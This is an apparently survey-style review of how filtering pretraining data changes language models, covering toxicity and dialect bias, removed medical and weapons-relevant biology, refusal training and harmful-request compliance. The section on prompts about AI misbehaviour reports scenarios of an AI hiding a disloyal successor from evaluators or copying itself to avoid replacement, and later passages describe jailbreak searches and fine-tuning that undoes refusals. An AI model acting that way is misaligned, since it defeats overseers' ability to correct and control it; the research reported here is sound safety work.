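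Another classifier may favor short documents instead, as Nait Saada and colleagues found when they used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and replies, as their trusted set. The bias arose because OpenOrca's own documents are short, and it disappeared when they gave the classifier equally short web pages for comparison.

Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. Essays with a high mark scored about 7.5 points above those with a low mark, whereas essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 70 points above essays on whether to travel in a group. Essays on the travel question tend to describe personal experiences, which are less like the text in the filter's trusted set.

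This filter is therefore poor at removing bad writing. It would keep many clumsy essays about advertising and discard good ones about travel. A model trained on the text the filter keeps would still encounter learners' mistakes on some subjects, but little informal personal writing of any quality. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model, so they could not measure how losing this writing affects a model's answers.

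### Dialect and text about minority groups

Toxicity filters make more serious mistakes with dialect. Welbl and colleagues scored tweets in African-American English and in what researchers call White-Aligned English, from an existing dataset with statistically inferred dialect labels. Perspective API gave a toxicity score above 0.5 to 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English and 15.4% of the others. The average scores were 0.36 and 0.26, both higher than the loosest cutoff that Welbl and colleagues used for training documents. These figures alone don't show whether the gap comes from bias or from real differences in content, but earlier research had found toxicity classifiers biased against African-American English.

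The model trained on all of C4 already predicted tweets in African-American English less well than the other tweets. Its loss was 5.53 compared with 4.77, which makes its perplexity more than twice as high. One likely cause is that the dialect makes up only about 0.07% of C4's documents, according to an estimate that Welbl and colleagues cite. Filtering the training text for toxicity raised the loss on both sets of tweets, but more for African-American English.

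Filtering also raised the loss on text about particular groups. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the standard model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for women. The standard model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on those about European Americans (3.68), but filtering raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans. Toxicity filters can therefore create differences between groups as well as widen existing ones.

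These losses may understate the effect on what a model writes, because a filter can greatly change a model's output while barely raising its loss per token. Welbl and colleagues give the example of an output filter that wrongly rejects nearly every text mentioning an actress. Such a filter would almost stop the model from producing these texts, and removing the same documents from the training text could have a similar effect.

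The filter made the model's continuations less toxic after prompts in both dialects. The share of tweet prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 72% to 22% for African-American English and from 59% to 14% for White-Aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity after prompts in either dialect, so the remaining gap between 22% and 14% may largely reflect the classifier's bias.

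In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured the quality of such continuations. They applied four detoxification methods to a GPT-2 model that had already been trained, so their results are only indirect evidence about pretraining filters. The method closest to a pretraining filter was further training on comments labelled non-toxic. The others used a classifier or a second language model to steer or select the output. To compare dialects fairly, they used tweets in White-Aligned English and versions of the same tweets in African-American English.

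All the methods that change the model's predictions disproportionately affected harmless text by or about minorities. One raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity. With another, stronger settings widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-Aligned English in the original model, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

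Crowdworkers then compared each modified model's continuations with the original model's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They rated the modified models lower on topic, fluency and style after prompts in African-American English than after prompts in White-Aligned English, and the difference was greatest for topic. One example tweet describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. The model with further training continued the White-Aligned English version with more about the man, but followed the African-American English version with an unrelated remark about a dress and being in one's 60s.

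A model that changes the subject after an unfamiliar prompt may be reverting to typical training text. It may also be steering back towards text the filter would accept. If the classifier treats the dialect itself as toxic, every further word of dialect makes the text less likely to pass the filter, so an ideal filtered model would shift towards standard English. That would affect the style of a reply but would not explain a change of subject.

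Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data behind toxicity classifiers. Labellers often misjudge African-American English as toxic because they are unfamiliar with it. Many genuinely toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are correlated with toxicity in the data. A pretraining filter that relies on the same labels would repeat these mistakes on a much larger scale. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of the dialect may have to switch to standard English to get useful results from such a model.

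## What happens when the prompt is about a subject removed from training?

A language model asked about a subject that its developer removed from the training text usually answers anyway. In experiments that removed medicine, most of the answers were wrong, and many drifted to another topic or repeated themselves. The same models could still learn to refuse medical questions. Other models, trained without the biology most relevant to weapons, answered questions about that biology well when the prompt contained the necessary facts.

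### Removing medicine by document or by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects because models of this size learn too little about those subjects to be tested on them. The models were supposed to keep their knowledge of biology, so the filter had to separate it from medicine, a closely related subject. They counted symptoms, treatments, disease, virology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, wellness, pregnancy or public health.

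The study compared three filters. The document filter drops every page that a classifier judges medical. Loss masking keeps medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so it isn't available even as context. Suppose the classifier flags the last three words of "Before lunch, the nurse inserted the catheter". With masking, the model gets the whole sentence as input but learns to predict only the first four words. With removal, it gets placeholders instead of the last three.

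The token classifier classifies each token in context, because "virus" can appear in a page about influenza or one about computer security. To create its training labels, Rathi and Radford ran documents through an existing language model and marked as medical any token that strongly activated at least two of the model's medical features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. These labels are noisy, and the finished classifier's output differed from them on about 11% of tokens.

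The document filter removed a lot of non-medical text and still kept a lot of medical text. It dropped 18% of pages, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens, so at least seven in ten of the pages it kept contained some.

### How much medicine the models learned

Rathi and Radford first measured the models' loss on medical research papers. To make the results easier to interpret, they estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss:

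slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Efficient training increases model size and the amount of text in equal proportion, so a model trained with 7,000 times less compute would be about 84 times smaller. By this rough estimate, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters, and the model with document filtering roughly matched an unfiltered one with 330 million. The slowdown grew with model size, so a larger model did not make up for the missing text.

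Loss can underestimate what a masked model has learned, because a model that is never trained to produce medical words could still represent some medical facts internally. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on multiple-choice questions, after training them on the format with questions from other benchmarks.

The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the American questions and on the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not affect scores in the other sciences or the humanities.

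When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a slight rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Starting to mask medical tokens only 40% of the way through training also weakened the effect, making the slowdown about ten times smaller. In the toxicity experiment by Ngo and colleagues, by contrast, a short final phase of training on filtered text achieved most of the reduction. A late change in the training text seems to alter a model's tone more easily than it removes facts the model has already learned.

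### Irrelevant, looping and false answers

Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models on chat data and gave them health questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, fluent and factually correct. The token-filtered model's answers were relevant and fluent about a third or a quarter as often as the unfiltered model's. They were correct a tenth as often according to the paper's main text, and as little as a twentieth as often according to a chart caption. The judge counted a true statement as correct even if it did not answer the question, so the share of useful answers was probably even lower. Document filtering had a milder effect. All the models did about equally well on ordinary instructions.

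The paper includes answers to five randomly selected questions. The table paraphrases the answers to three of them, which the unfiltered model got broadly right.

| Question | Document filtering | Loss masking | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do adults usually get botulism? | From food poisoning, with Salmonella and fungal toxins among the causes | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | Through cell division, repeated many times |
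| How does a cold differ from Covid? | A cold occurs below 40°F, Covid below 70°F | Both go with temperatures below 0°C | A cold is a lack of heat, and so is Covid |
| Can diabetic retinopathy be corrected? | It is a rare genetic condition of the pancreas | Diet and exercise help to manage diabetes | Therapy needs empathy and understanding |

The errors in these answers are systematic. A filter that removes medical uses of "cold" leaves the uses that refer to temperature, and all three filtered models interpreted the word that way. A prompt about retinopathy produced advice on diet or therapy, presumably because the filter's definition of medicine left out wellness and psychology. Asked about curing lung cancer, the token-removal model recommended regular lung cleaning and lung maintenance.

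This looks like the reinterpretation that Bayes' rule predicts for an ideal learner. The answers also show some signs of partly reverting to typical training text, since several use the same stock sentence about a condition resulting from "a combination of factors". Five questions are too few to show how often either happens.

Repetitive loops were also common. The masked model wrote that the most common cause of lung cancer is lung cancer, then repeated the sentence. Another answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. These loops fit the earlier account of breakdown. But a small model can also loop without any filtering, and the document-filtered model listed the types of lung cancer as "lung cancer, lung cancer, and lung cancer".

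For a user, the fluent but false answers are the most dangerous. One model wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The masked model described a blood clot in an artery as an infection of the heart and liver, in the same confident style as a correct answer. None of the filtered models' answers to the five questions contained an admission of ignorance. This is probably because of the effect of fine-tuning on default responses, mentioned earlier, since a model that has learned to answer every question will also answer those on a removed subject.

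### Teaching the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether further training could replace these answers with refusals. They fine-tuned each chat model on health questions paired with a one-sentence refusal and ordinary instructions paired with a normal reply. They then tested the models on new examples of both kinds, running the whole procedure with three random seeds.

The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst, because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

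This failure depended partly on the form of the refusal. In a second test, the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. Token removal again did much better than no filtering, but this time the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests. Apparently, it could tell the two kinds of question apart and had trouble using that distinction only when refusals were full sentences.

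Measurements inside the models support this. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each model's internal state to separate medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones, and the difference was smaller in larger models. A model can therefore represent that a text is medical while knowing very little medicine.

One explanation is that the filtered model distinguishes tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. It can learn to refuse a question containing "botulism" without having learned what the word means. Recognising toxicity is harder, because toxic text often consists of ordinary words.

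The explanation fits the advantage of token removal, because token removal is the only one of the three methods that also keeps medical tokens out of the model's input. Masking leaves those tokens in the context during training, so they are less unfamiliar to the model, and masking did not improve refusals. But the explanation does not account for why document filtering did worse than no filtering, since an unfiltered model has no untrained subject to detect.

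Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on models with 61 million parameters to test whether they could distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Probes on all the models separated either field from non-medical text about equally well. But probes on the token-filtered models were much worse at telling the two fields apart than probes on the unfiltered and document-filtered models. A developer who removed both subjects could probably train a token-filtered model to refuse questions on both, but would struggle to make it answer one and refuse the other. Larger models might do better, as they did at separating medical from non-medical tokens.

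If the model refuses prompts because their tokens are unfamiliar, it could also refuse harmless ones. A badly misspelled question about a recipe, for example, may contain token sequences that were rare or absent in training. The ordinary instructions in the refusal test would not reveal this problem if they were cleanly written. If adding typos to them increased refusals, that would support the explanation. It would also mean that removing a subject and then training refusals had made the model worse at handling messy writing.

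### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

*Deep Ignorance* reports on larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and on a subject closer to the real concern, biology that could be relevant to making weapons. The experimenters used a blocklist of 6,178 terms, mostly names of viruses, cell types and laboratory techniques, and removed any document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For one model, they applied the same blocklist in the final stage. For a second model, they used a classifier to recheck the documents that the blocklist had caught in that stage, and restored those classified as harmless.

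The test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It covers background knowledge rather than instructions for making a weapon. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the experimenters had three other language models choose answers from the options alone, without seeing the questions. The table gives separate scores for the 405 questions that all three got right.

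| Training text | All questions | Guessable questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist throughout | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Blocklist, then classifier in the final stage | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The last column is the best guide to what the models knew. Chance is 25%, so the filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Even the remaining margin may not reflect knowledge, because the filtered models scored at chance when the experimenters hid the options and calculated the probability of each answer separately. The models may have done better on the standard version only because they could compare the options.

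A failed experiment suggests the same. The experimenters added documents with false information about the removed subject, expecting the models to do worse on the test, but in many cases the scores rose. The experimenters suspect that text with the vocabulary of biology, even if false, helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

Filtering did little harm to unrelated abilities. The model with the milder filter scored 44.7% on MMLU, against 45.7% for the unfiltered model. It scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model on LAMBADA, where the strictest toxicity filter in the experiments by Welbl and colleagues had badly hurt performance.

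The experimenters then supplied the missing information in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, with instructions to make them hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. The filter had removed facts about the subject but left most of the models' ability to use a text on it.

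However, the test required little of this ability, because each answer was in the abstract and a model could often succeed by matching words in the passage to words in an option. Combining facts from several papers, or noticing a mistake in one, would be harder without background knowledge. The filter also kept much related biology in the training data, including any document with only one listed term. A model trained with token removal might do worse, because the passage would be full of tokens it had never trained on. Giving Rathi and Radford's models a medical passage with each question would show how much this matters.

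The result limits what filtering can do for an assistant that can search the web, since a search may return what the developer removed. *Deep Ignorance* also suggests that a company that controls access to its model could use this result by filtering the subject out of training and then giving trusted users a database of the missing material.

Anthropic's experiment found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions from the same family of tests fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction because it removes a third of the model's margin over chance. Scores on tests of harmless knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model scored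 only about nine points above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a more knowledgeable model would respond to the same filter.

### Prompts about AI misbehaviour

A developer might also remove a subject to influence how a model behaves. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A base model prompted to respond as an AI assistant might draw on them to predict what the assistant would do. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with and without discussion of AI.

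Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that targeted general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents. They replaced these with repeats of documents that had passed, to keep the amount of text equal.

They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety.

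| Base model's training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the base model choose the misaligned action less often. The formula for an ideal learner would predict this if many of the documents in which an AI faces such a choice end badly. But the filter also removed favourable and neutral discussion, so the model had little text about AI to learn from and presumably had to generalise from text about people, such as employees who are honest with their employers.

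Adding favourable examples had a much larger effect than filtering. These were synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose the aligned action. Tice and colleagues generated them only for the article scenarios, yet misaligned choices also fell sharply in the textbook scenarios. Combining the filter with these documents gave similar results to the documents alone.

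All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between replies. Misaligned choices became less common in the models that had started with the highest rates. But when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added aligned examples. The filtered model also remained substantially more misaligned than the model with added examples. Post-training therefore did not make up for the missing aligned examples, although its safety data dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, not with AIs deceiving their developers.

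One objection to filtering is that a model without this background cannot judge its options. Tice and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves, noting that the filtered model probably doesn't know why deceptive behaviour by an AI is harmful. For example, an assistant might learn that its developers plan to replace it and have the chance to copy itself to another server. If its training data included ordinary computing text that treats backups as good practice, but nothing about AI systems evading human control, it might see the copy as a sensible precaution.

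The filtered base model does not seem to have been simply guessing. Random choices would be misaligned 50% of the time, and its rates were 31% and 22%, further from 50% than the unfiltered model's. But it may have relied on the wording of the options. In the scenario about a successor, the misaligned option openly mentions misleading evaluators, which a model could reject from a general knowledge of honesty. The objection applies most to harmful actions that sound reasonable, which a test with two clearly described options measures poorly.

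Adding stories of misaligned AI to the training data also gave the base model background about such behaviour, but the model did slightly worse in the article scenarios and no better in the textbook ones. After post-training, however, the model trained on those stories chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They trained only one model of each kind, so part of the difference could be chance.

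The open-book method from *Deep Ignorance* could test the objection more directly. The experimenter would give the filtered and unfiltered models the same scenarios again, adding an explanation of why developers need to be able to monitor and replace an AI system, without stating which action is right. If the filtered model lacked relevant background, its choices should improve more than the unfiltered model's, especially where the harmful action sounds harmless.

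## Does filtering help or hurt the handling of harmful requests?

A model trained on filtered text writes less toxic text than one trained on unfiltered text. It is also worse at recognising toxic text, and after post-training it may comply with harmful requests slightly more often. The increase in compliance was found in small models, and adding refusals and rewritten versions of the harmful pages to the pretraining text reversed it in the same experiments. Filtering has worked much better at keeping models from learning specialist knowledge, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon.

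The case for filtering is that training a model to refuse leaves most of what it learned in pretraining in place, so anything that undoes the refusals can bring the old behaviour back. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters ordinary safety training, after which it complied with almost no harmful requests. When they then fine-tuned it on school maths problems, it complied with 38.8% of the harmful requests. A model that had never learned to write harmful text would have no such behaviour for the maths training to bring back. It also wouldn't need to recognise harmful requests, however well disguised, because it couldn't fulfil them.

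The opposing case is that a strict filter leaves a model able to comply with harmful requests but removes its means of recognizing that it shouldn't. On this view, fulfilling most harmful requests takes no special knowledge. A model trained on thousands of honest letters from banks can write a fraudulent one, and a model that has learned what people are proud of can work out how to insult them. To refuse, it has to tell the fraudulent letter from the honest one and the insult from the joke, which it learns from examples of fraud and abuse and from other people's reactions to them.

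### Writing toxic text and recognising it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both abilities in the same models. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, removing documents that scored above a cutoff on Perspective API. One version instead used C4's original word blocklist, and another used an inverse filter, which removed only the least toxic documents.

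The researchers measured toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts. To measure how well each model recognised toxic text, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples of hateful and offensive text and tested it on new ones. The table gives results for two of the four recognition tests. ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about minority groups, and DynaHate contains adversarial examples chosen because they are hard to classify.

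| Version of C4 | Documents kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Recognition, ToxiGen | Recognition, DynaHate (round 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic removed | 92% | 87.8 | 49.6 | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| Everything | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Cutoff 0.7 | 86% | 71.3 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Cutoff 0.5 | 76% | 65.2 | 30.0 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Cutoff 0.3 | 61% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 90.2 | 75.6 |
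| Word blocklist | 79% | 74.7 | 31.8 | 90.7 | 81.8 |

Filtering reduced both toxic output and the models' ability to recognize toxic text, but not at the same rate. On toxic prompts, the 0.5 cutoff reduced toxic output about two thirds as much as the 0.3 cutoff did, with about a quarter of the loss in recognition on DynaHate. The strictest cutoff hardly affected recognition on ToxiGen, so most of the loss was on the difficult cases. The blocklist reduced recognition about as much as the 0.5 cutoff did and prevented less toxic output.

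Having less text to train on does not explain the loss in recognition. Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that kept only 46% of documents, and both recognition and toxic output increased slightly. They could not explain these increases from the quality scores, because removing the highest-quality pages instead had much the same effect.

Small differences in these results are unreliable because the paper contains two sets of recognition scores for the model trained on all of C4, and they differ by up to 1.9 points. Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter to developers who want a model for content moderation, but its gains over unfiltered text were only 0.3 to 2.0 points. The 8.6-point fall at the strictest cutoff is too large to dismiss this way.

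Every model had trained on labelled examples before the test, so the strictly filtered model still had trouble after being taught directly what counts as hateful. That is stronger evidence against strict filtering than the same failure in a base model without that training would be. But labelling a statement as hateful is a different task from noticing that a politely worded request would cause harm, and none of Longpre and colleagues' recognition tests involved requests.

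They concluded that developers should preserve a model's ability to recognize toxic content during pretraining and rely on later methods to curb toxic output. This advice works only if those methods are effective on a model trained on a lot of abusive text.

### Adding abuse on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested that assumption and found that some methods applied after pretraining work better on models whose pretraining data included 4chan text. The study trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, adding enough 4chan text to make up between 0% and 25% of the total, in steps of five points. It trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

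Their reasoning concerns the way a network represents concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal states. Networks have more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The experimenters define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where each v is a vector of length 1 pointing in a concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to every other, and 1 means that it shares a line with another concept. Suppose that toxicity nearly shares a direction with anger. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also make it worse at writing about angry people.

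The first test used a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions. With 12 directions in 4 dimensions, the largest entanglement must be at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. Adding examples of them lowered their entanglement towards the others' level of about 0.8.

If toxicity behaves the same way in a language model, training on more toxic text should make toxicity easier to separate from other concepts. The experimenters trained a linear classifier on the output of each attention head to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. But the model with 4chan text had more heads with very high accuracy, and these are the heads that matter for the experimenters'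 method of reducing toxicity.

That method, activation steering, shifts the internal states of the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity while the model writes. It is a deliberate intervention, unrelated to the steering back that a filter may cause. The table compares models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common post-training method that teaches a model to favour the better of two replies.

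| Method | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% → 10% | ToxiGen, 0% → 10% | Loss, 0% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 → 46.1 | 41.4 → 49.5 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 31.0 → 24.8 | 32.1 → 29.1 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak activation steering | 24.8 → 20.1 | 36.3 → 16.3 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium activation steering | 20.4 → 14.3 | 28.3 → 8.2 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong activation steering | 13.3 → 7.1 | 19.8 → 2.6 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
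| DPO | 29.7 → 13.0 | 38.9 → 27.5 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

Adding 4chan text made the model more toxic without any intervention, but less toxic when combined with activation steering, DPO or supervised fine-tuning. With activation steering, the benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text and shrank beyond that, although the steered models were still less toxic than the one trained on C4 alone. With DPO, the benefit levelled off between 10% and 15% and was smaller at 20%. With supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the most basic kind of post-training, the 4chan text helped little at any level. At 10%, the fine-tuned model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 25.8, against 28.0 with no 4chan text.

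The results for strong steering overstate the advantage of the model trained on 10% 4chan text, because steering damaged that model more, raising its loss to 3.23 and nearly doubling its perplexity. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 10% model with strong steering of the clean model, since their losses are about equal (2.85 and 2.88). Their scores on RealToxicityPrompts are 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage disappears on that test, but it remains large on ToxiGen. The results for DPO and for the written instruction are more convincing, because the two models' losses barely differ.

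Toxicity scores measure how rude a text is, not whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the experimenters also ran an automated search for wordings that make a model comply with such requests. Without activation steering, the search succeeded on about 80% of requests for both the clean model and the 10% model. With strong steering, its success rate fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. With only 200 requests, that gap could easily be due to chance.

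Text from 4chan is also much more concentrated abuse than what a typical filter removes, and none of the models was trained on text filtered by toxicity score. The results show that training on some abusive text can help some later methods, but not that restoring ordinary web pages that a toxicity filter had rejected would help too. A model trained this way also depends more on its safeguards than one trained without the abusive text, because anyone who downloads it and switches off the steering has the more toxic model.

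### Training only on the safest pages

Maini and colleagues address more directly how a filter affects an assistant. They rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, using two classifiers and keeping the higher rating to miss as little harmful text as possible. They then pretrained a series of models, starting with one trained on all the text and one trained only on the pages rated 0.

The remaining models trained on the safest pages plus rewritten harmful material. A language model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 in formats such as lessons and podcasts, adding context and warnings. One page consisted of a postcard of a 1920 lynching, its caption and a website's menus. In the rewritten version, a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. Finally, a language model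 turned these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

All the models went through the same instruction and safety training, followed by fine-tuning on maths problems.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Pages rated 0 only | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

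Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never read unsafe text fails to learn how to respond to it. The figures are compatible with that, but also with other explanations. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is modest and might shrink in another training run with a different random seed. It also appeared only after the maths fine-tuning; straight after safety training, the models being compared complied with almost no harmful requests. The experiment therefore measures how long refusals last and provides little evidence about whether a filtered model can learn to refuse.

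Requiring a rating of 0 is also very strict, because it excludes pages rated 1, which may include sober history, health advice and warnings about fraud. Ngo and colleagues' filter removed many documents that opposed hateful views, and this one probably did something similar. Losing text that condemns harmful acts may have affected the model more than losing text that describes them. The rewritten pages restored the condemnation, and compliance fell by ten points.

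The series also includes no model that combines refusals and moral education with unfiltered text, since every model with those additions had trained on the safest pages. Adding refusals might lower compliance by just as much without a filter. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding stories of well-behaved AI to unfiltered text worked about as well as combining those stories with a filter.

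The full set of changes made the base model safer before any post-training. The ordinary base model completed harmful texts 44% of the time when given their beginnings, compared with 11% for the model trained with the safety data. The full method also uses a special tag to mark harmful passages during pretraining. With the tag, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the maths fine-tuning. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the figure was about 30%, which suggests that timing matters as well as content.

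A model can also achieve a low compliance rate by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects and found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals, although their introduction mentions a modest increase.

### Why filtering works better for specialist knowledge

These results contrast with those for biology. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models still lacked most of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject. The paper suggests that the results differ because models learn knowledge and propensities differently. A model can learn precise facts only from the few documents that contain them, whereas a propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, doesn't depend on any particular fact.

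To test this, they took two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text, and attacked both in several ways. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of compliance. These results fit the explanation, but the models had 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 6.9 billion in the biology experiments, and the researchers warn against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

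The amount of text each filter removed is also consistent with this explanation. Removing about 8% of documents halved the model's advantage over guessing on the biology questions. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter removed 39% of C4, but the model still had a toxicity score of 55.0 after toxic prompts. Toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words and grammar, so a model can assemble it from what the filter leaves.

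But the line between knowledge and propensities is not entirely sharp, because the biology filter also failed once the prompt contained the missing facts. Both kinds of filter work only if the prompt doesn't supply what they removed. A user can supply rudeness in a sentence or two, but has to find a scientific paper to supply virology.

If this is right, how well filtering removes a subject depends mainly on how much information a model would need to recover it. Some toxic language should be easy to remove for good. The coded insults of a particular forum, for example, are arbitrary, so a model that has never read them cannot guess their meaning. Some dangerous knowledge should be hard to remove, because a capable model could work it out from general science. Nobody has published an experiment that compares filters on subjects chosen to vary in this respect.

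Part of the contrast also comes from how researchers score the two kinds of test. A biology question has a right answer, so a model that tries to help but gets the facts wrong fails the test and counts as safe. In tests of harmful requests, a willing answer can count as unsafe even if it would be useless to the person asking. The grader in *Deep Ignorance* considered the quality of the answer, but a filtered model could still look less safe on a test of willingness than it would be in practice.

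The other explanation, that a model has to understand harm in order to avoid it, is weaker as a general rule. It implies that filtering out a subject should make a model worse at refusing questions about it. In the medical experiments, document filtering did make refusals worse, but token removal improved them. The explanation fits better where refusing depends on judgement. A moderator has to understand a veiled threat to recognize it, whereas a model can decline questions that name a nerve agent without understanding the agent.

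This favours removing narrow, fact-heavy subjects and filtering toxic text more lightly. In Longpre and colleagues' results, a moderate toxicity filter keeps most of the benefit, and Maini and colleagues' additions give the model examples of how to handle the requests that remain. SLUNG and safety reflection are attempts to keep harmful text in training without teaching the model to produce it.

### When the user needs the offensive words

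Less harmful output is a mistake when the user needs harmful text translated, quoted or corrected faithfully. A woman who has received threats in a language she can't read may ask for a translation to take to the police. A moderator may want an exact quotation from a long thread, and a novelist may want the spelling corrected in a racist character's speech.

The formula for an ideal learner implies that a filter could cause such mistakes. Suppose that a type of web page gives a threatening message in Spanish, followed by an English translation. In the raw corpus, 80% of the translations are faithful and 20% tone the message down. An English toxicity filter accepts 5% of the pages with a faithful translation and 30% of the others. (The numbers are invented.) The share of accepted pages that tone the message down is then

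0.2 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 60%.

A model that fits these pages perfectly would soften three threats in five. It would not mention the change unless the pages usually included a note about it, so the woman in the example would have no way to tell that a threat had been softened.

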